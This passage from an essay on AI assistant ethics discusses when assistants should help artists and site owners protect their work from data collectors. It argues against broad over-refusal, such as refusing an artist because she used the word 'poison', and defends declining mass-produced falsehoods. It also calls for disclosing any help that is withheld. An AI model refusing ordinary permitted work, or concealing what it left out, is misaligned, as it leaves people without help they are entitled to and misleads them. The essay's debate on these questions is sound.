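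The assistant should be just as honest when it helps only in part. If it builds a maze for a site owner but leaves out the believable errors she asked for, it should tell her what it left out, so that she knows what is on her website even if she disagrees with the decision.

### Do refusals favour the powerful?

Critics can object that refusals mostly hurt people with few other options. A government can hire programmers and run an open-weight model that refuses nothing, and a large company can build its own tools. An illustrator may have only a subscription to a chatbot made by one of the companies she is angry with. If the chatbot refuses to help her, the company that took her pictures also limits how she can respond.

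The objection is right about broad refusals. An assistant that refuses to help an artist because she used the word "poison" leaves her worse off and protects nobody. That is a strong reason to help with cases A to C, in which people change their own data or act on their own websites. An artist can do a lot to protect her work without publishing anything false.

The argument for helping is much weaker in case D. Powerful groups have more use for mass-produced falsehoods than an illustrator does, because they can also pay for the accounts and websites to spread them. A willing assistant would save them work and make their campaigns harder to distinguish from everyone else's. A refusal won't stop them, since they can turn to open-weight models, but it keeps the assistant from adding to the supply of falsehoods. The illustrator loses little, since false medical pages wouldn't have protected her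 pictures.

Whether an assistant favours the powerful also depends on how it treats the people who collect data. If it writes a start-up a crawler that ignores robots.txt and disguises itself as an ordinary browser, but refuses to help a site owner block or delay that crawler, it has taken the collector's side, even if it can cite a rule for each answer. Anthropic's ban on getting round other platforms' terms and safeguards seems to rule out the disguised crawler, at least on sites whose terms forbid it. An assistant that applies the ban to protesters should also apply it to the start-up and to its own maker's engineers.
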